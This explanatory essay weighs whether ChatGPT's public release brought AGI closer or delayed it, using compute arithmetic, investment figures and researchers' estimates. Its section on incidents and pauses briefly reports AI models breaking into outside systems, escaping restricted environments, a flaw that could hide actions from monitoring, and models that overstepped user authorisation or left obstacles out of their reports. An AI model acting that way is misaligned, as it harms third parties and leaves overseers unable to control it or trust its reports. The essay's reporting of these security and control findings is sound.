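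When Chollet spoke, ChatGPT had been public for about 18 months. Even if all research had stopped during that time, it would have delayed AGI by only 18 months, so most of the delay he described had to be still to come. His figure makes sense only if researchers were going to neglect the right ideas for years.

#### Closed publication

Laboratories became more secretive. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In its March 2023 paper on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size or training, citing competition and safety. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, said on the podcast that Google's Gemini paper also lacked technical details. He thought the industry was betting that a few laboratories would make the breakthroughs by themselves, although open exchange had produced language models.

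Companies outside the leading laboratories are usually only months behind, which suggests that secrecy has not delayed the field by many years. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without explaining the training in detail. Four months later DeepSeek published a method with similar results. This suggests that rivals can quickly rediscover a good idea once they know it works. It is less informative about ideas that nobody had because laboratories didn't publish the papers that would have prompted them.

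#### Concentration on language models

Chollet's main evidence that language models were a detour was that they did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, his original test, in which a player works out a rule from a few coloured grids. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether AI would be on track for AGI if a model solved 80% of the test within a year. Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", but wanted the model to succeed without training on material that anticipated the test.

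Six months later OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Because OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public examples, the result didn't clearly meet Chollet's condition, but Willison (2024) quotes him calling it "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, has since scored 99.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-3. Both models are based on the technology that Chollet considered a detour.

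He can reply that size alone didn't produce these results. In the interview, he had said a general system needs to combine memory with a deep search for solutions, which is fairly close to what a model does when it reasons through many steps. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still held that training ever larger models on text had stopped improving their ability to generalise. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he also thinks the focus on size led the field to confuse memorised skills with general intelligence.

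On this view, the hype delayed AGI by keeping companies on larger models when they should have been working on reasoning. But OpenAI released o1 less than two years after ChatGPT and built it on a large language model, so those years weren't wasted. For the delay to be five to ten years, the hype would have to have done more, such as drawing people away from an entirely different approach that would have worked by now.

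The boom may have increased the number of researchers working on such an approach. Chollet said that the number of people working on AI had grown about a thousandfold since 2015 or 2016. If that is roughly right, and only 1% of today's researchers work on something other than language models, they outnumber the whole field of 2015 by ten to one. Submissions to the NeurIPS conference roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the number on other approaches fell only if their share fell by more than half.

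Counting people or papers leaves out computing power, and a researcher with a new design may need a lot of it to show that it works. But some of the boom's money reached the critics. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on world models, and Chollet and Knoop offered more than $1 million in prizes for progress on ARC and required winners to publish their methods.

### Chips and engineers that serve users

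A chip that answers questions about recipes can't run an experiment at the same time. Anthropic's users accounted for at most about a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so if it had closed its products and kept all the chips, research would have had at most about 50% more. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it gains 50% in about three and a half months:

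log(1.5) ÷ log(4) = 0.29 years

The users also brought in more than five times the cost of the compute used to serve them, so users help a company's research when it is short of money. When chips are scarce, as Anthropic told investors they were in 2026, users compete with research for them, but their payments still help buy the next year's chips.

It is harder to measure how many engineers chatbots divert from research. When Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, he moved staff onto improving ChatGPT. The projects he postponed were mostly other products, such as advertising and shopping tools, so the episode doesn't show that research lost people.

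### Incidents, pauses and regulation

Accidents and public opposition could slow AI more directly. OpenAI interrupted its work three times in 2026.

| Month | What OpenAI stopped | Immediate cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Growing risks in internal development and testing | Two weeks |
| September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
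| October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal safety tests | Replaced on 17 November |

Reinforcement learning here means training in which a model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score.

The August pause followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test under reduced safeguards when they got onto the internet and into other companies' systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally. In explaining the pause, OpenAI said the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

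The September pause also began inside the company, after a research model exploited a configuration error. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

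Neither pause was a response to what people did with ChatGPT. A company that built the same models without releasing them would have faced the same problems, perhaps with less outside pressure to fix them.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a mixed case. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed OpenAI's own tests, including tests of honesty. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done. OpenAI found the faults in internal testing, but they stopped a launch because customers were about to rely on the model.

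The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. They delayed AGI by less than that if other research continued or if a rival was going to get there first, and some of the security work would have been necessary eventually. Cancelling GPT-6.1 kept an improved model from customers for seven weeks at most, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. The new model still had related faults. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, when describing its work, the new model left out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

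Other restrictions did come from public use. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, but legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT became popular. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. These measures have probably delayed AGI very little so far, because Italy's ban affected use, not research, and the European rules mostly require developers to document their models and manage risks.

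People disagreed about whether public chatbots would lead to more regulation or less. In early 2023, in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), one commenter expected ChatGPT and image generators to alarm ordinary people and lead them to support regulation. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought regulation would be much harder once both Microsoft and Google had committed themselves to AI. The first commenter also pointed out that large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

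A coordinated slowdown would delay AGI far more than anything that has happened so far. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when safety work falls behind. If governments agreed to a slowdown of several years, partly because voters had used chatbots and worried about what came next, it could delay AGI by more than public releases had sped it up.

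### If investors lose confidence

AI has lost funding before. The British government cut its support for AI research after a critical report in 1973, and the market collapsed in the late 1980s for "expert systems" (programs that applied rules written by specialists). Both times, AI had failed to do what its supporters had promised.

The compute example from the last section gives a rough idea of what a crash could cost. Suppose again that AGI needs 100 times as much training compute as today's largest run. This takes 2.9 years if compute grows fivefold a year. Now suppose that a crash freezes spending for three years along the way. Chips still become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so compute grows 2.2-fold during the freeze (1.3³). The remaining 45-fold increase takes another 2.4 years at fivefold growth:

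3 + log(45.5) ÷ log(5) = 5.4 years

The crash would therefore delay AGI by about two and a half years. If investors stayed cautious afterwards and compute grew only threefold a year, the delay would be about three and a half years.

The effect of releasing chatbots depends on how fast compute would have grown without the boom, which the comparison above between a crash and an endless boom leaves out. If compute would have tripled each year anyway, AGI would have taken 4.2 years, and a boom followed by a crash delays it by a little over a year. If compute would only have doubled each year, AGI would have taken 6.6 years, and the same boom and crash bring it forward by a little over a year.

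The chips and what researchers had learned would survive a crash. After the telecoms crash of 2001, much of the optical fibre stayed in the ground, and later internet companies used it cheaply. AI chips wear out and become outdated much faster than fibre, but for a few years researchers might be able to rent them at very low prices.

### Do public releases still matter?

Laboratories can now use a model in their own research before anyone outside knows about it. Such models may speed up progress toward AGI even if they are never released. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was one such internal model, and OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

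Both leading companies report heavy internal use of their own AI. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, and OpenAI's research staff use 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of their own. If an agent's workday were worth a researcher's, OpenAI would have the output of a research staff nearly seven times as large. But some of the agents' work may be repeated attempts, or experiments that a person wouldn't have bothered to run.

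OpenAI also rates how much its models could contribute to improving AI. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement, according to the system card that the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the April 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI defined "High" as helping each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI does not place the model at the next level, "Critical", which requires fully automated AI research, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

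#### When acceleration sustains itself

An AI that speeds up research may not start a self-sustaining acceleration, because later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose researchers need 12 months to double the efficiency of their AI, and each further doubling takes twice as much work as the one before because they have already made the easier improvements. If each doubling makes them 1.5 times as fast, the second takes 16 months (12 × 2 ÷ 1.5) and the third about 21, so progress slows down even though AI is helping a great deal. If each doubling makes them 2.5 times as fast, the second takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7, so progress keeps speeding up. In this example, the acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling makes research more than twice as fast.

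The companies' figures don't show which case applies. Code and agent workdays are inputs to research, and faster progress could also come from the growing number of chips. To separate the effect of AI from that of more chips, researchers would have to measure how quickly a laboratory improves its methods with fixed compute, and compare teams that use the newest AI with teams that don't. OpenAI says that by March 2028 AI systems working alongside its researchers may be doing "a significant fraction" of its research, which is an ambitious goal.

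#### What releases still affect

Even if internal use is now the main way AI speeds up AI research, laboratories still pay for much of their compute by selling access to models. OpenAI can also delay its own use of a model for safety reasons. Before extending the internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour and built Control Room, a system that can monitor and stop the model's tasks.

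Releasing a model that can do research also gives people outside OpenAI, including those at companies trying to catch up with it, a new way to speed up their work. This helps those companies more than OpenAI, which already had the model. If OpenAI is likely to reach AGI first, the release might therefore affect which company comes second more than when AGI arrives.

### The case for releasing gradually

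In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI defended public releases in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. OpenAI said that releasing increasingly strong models gives people and governments time to see what AI can do, adapt the economy and write rules. It also lets the company learn from mistakes while they are still fairly small. OpenAI thought it would be very hard to plan everything in advance because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

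Releasing chatbots could give people more time to prepare for AGI even if it brings AGI closer. In a hypothetical example, AGI would arrive in 2045 without public chatbots, and the public would first see anything like it in 2043. With public chatbots, AGI arrives in 2040, but people have been using weaker versions since 2022. AGI comes five years sooner, but people have 18 years of warning instead of two. The extra warning helps only if people use it to prepare.

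A fuller copy of the statement, *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, adds that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and be followed by a slow "takeoff", the period in which the first AGI leads to much more powerful systems. The reasons it gives for wanting AGI soon are that developers might find it easier to coordinate now than later, and that there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that exists before anyone knows how to build AGI with it. If researchers found the missing idea in 2040, when the world might have thousands of times as many chips, they could immediately use it on an enormous scale. If they found it earlier, they would have to wait for factories to make more chips, which would slow the takeoff.

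*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this reasoning and several ways it could fail. The supply of compute could jump because of a new kind of chip or a sudden increase in investment. A ban on large training runs could create an overhang, since chips would accumulate while the ban lasted. The time before takeoff might also be more valuable than OpenAI assumed, in which case a slow takeoff wouldn't make up for the years lost.

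The overhang argument is harder to apply to the chatbot boom, because the boom's effect depends on whether today's methods lead to AGI. If they do, companies are using the new chips as they arrive, and progress should be fairly smooth. If LeCun is right and AGI needs a different design, companies are filling data centres with chips that could run that design as soon as somebody finds it. In that case, releasing chatbots would have made a sudden jump more likely, even if it had also delayed the discovery.

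Other critics doubted OpenAI's motives or its timing. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares the statement to an imagined one in which ExxonMobil calls preventing climate change its core value and promises to follow environmentalists' advice once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased but still want to know why the company doesn't start now. OpenAI did say it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release, such as "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits, but it didn't say how anyone would measure this. Google was already hurrying to respond to ChatGPT when OpenAI published the statement.

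In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. It later described this as excessive caution that came from expecting AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, saying that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was already gradual, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. On his account, a company can release models gradually and still hold one back when it is worried, much as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

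There is little evidence that public chatbots have prepared people for AGI. In the LEAP survey, the public's average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 hardly changed between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, while the experts' rating rose. Governments may have learned more than the public. Britain set up its AI taskforce within five months of ChatGPT's release, and it probably wouldn't have acted so quickly if only a few companies had seen the technology.

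### Attempts at a net estimate

The most explicit attempt to calculate ChatGPT's effect on the date of AGI is an early 2023 exchange between Habryka and Paul Christiano in the comments on Christiano's post. Christiano led some of OpenAI's early work on training with human feedback.

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano objected that the public had been underestimating language models and would have realized it soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

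They then compared the $10 billion with all investment in AI, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, including large companies' internal spending. That makes the increase 2% to 5%. Christiano thought a lasting increase of this size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. If progress were proportional to spending, spending 5% more for one year would bring AGI forward by about two and a half weeks (0.05 × 52), so he was presumably allowing for diminishing returns.

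Christiano estimated that, on net, AGI would come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release, while Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT brought in would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and count for three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense.

Both estimates depend heavily on total yearly spending. Another commenter thought Habryka's figure was far too high, because companies could hardly hire enough people to spend that much in a year, and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20% increase, and Christiano's rule of thumb would give roughly eight to ten weeks instead of one or two.

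The $10 billion now looks low. Private investment in generative AI companies alone rose by about $22 billion in 2023, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026. But some of that money would have come without ChatGPT, as Christiano argued, so these figures don't show how much investment ChatGPT caused. Christiano and Habryka wrote only a few months after the launch, and Christiano said he hadn't thought about his estimate much.

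| Estimate | What it compares | Effect on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, early 2023 | ChatGPT's release with no release | 1–4 weeks sooner |
| Habryka, early 2023 | The effects of ChatGPT, including the race it started | 8–16 weeks sooner |
| Chollet, June 2024 | OpenAI's secrecy and the language model boom with a more open and varied field | 5–10 years later |

Christiano and Chollet disagree partly because they imagine different alternatives to what happened. Christiano supposes that ChatGPT wasn't launched but everything else stayed the same, including the release of GPT-4 four months later. Chollet imagines a field in which laboratories kept publishing and most researchers worked on something else, which would have required much more than OpenAI keeping ChatGPT private. The launch could therefore have sped up AGI slightly even if the boom as a whole delayed it.

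A proper estimate of the net effect would require choosing one alternative history for comparison. It would also require knowing how much higher spending speeds up research, how much of the extra work addresses the abilities AI still lacks for AGI, and how likely a crash or a long political slowdown is. Researchers still dispute what AGI requires, so they would disagree about how much of the extra work is relevant. Someone who thinks language models need only more compute and better memory will count most of the boom as progress, while LeCun would count much of it as a diversion.

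Ordinary statistical methods don't help much in estimating the net effect. Every major laboratory knew about ChatGPT within days, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. Companies also release models when their technology has improved, so faster progress after a release may have the same cause as the release itself. And because AGI hasn't arrived by most definitions, researchers can only study substitutes such as benchmark scores and spending.

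Researchers could still measure parts of the effect. Google's internal plans from before November 2022 would show which language model projects it had already approved and when it intended to release them. Comparing those dates with the actual release dates would show how many months ChatGPT saved at Google, but not whether that brought AGI closer.
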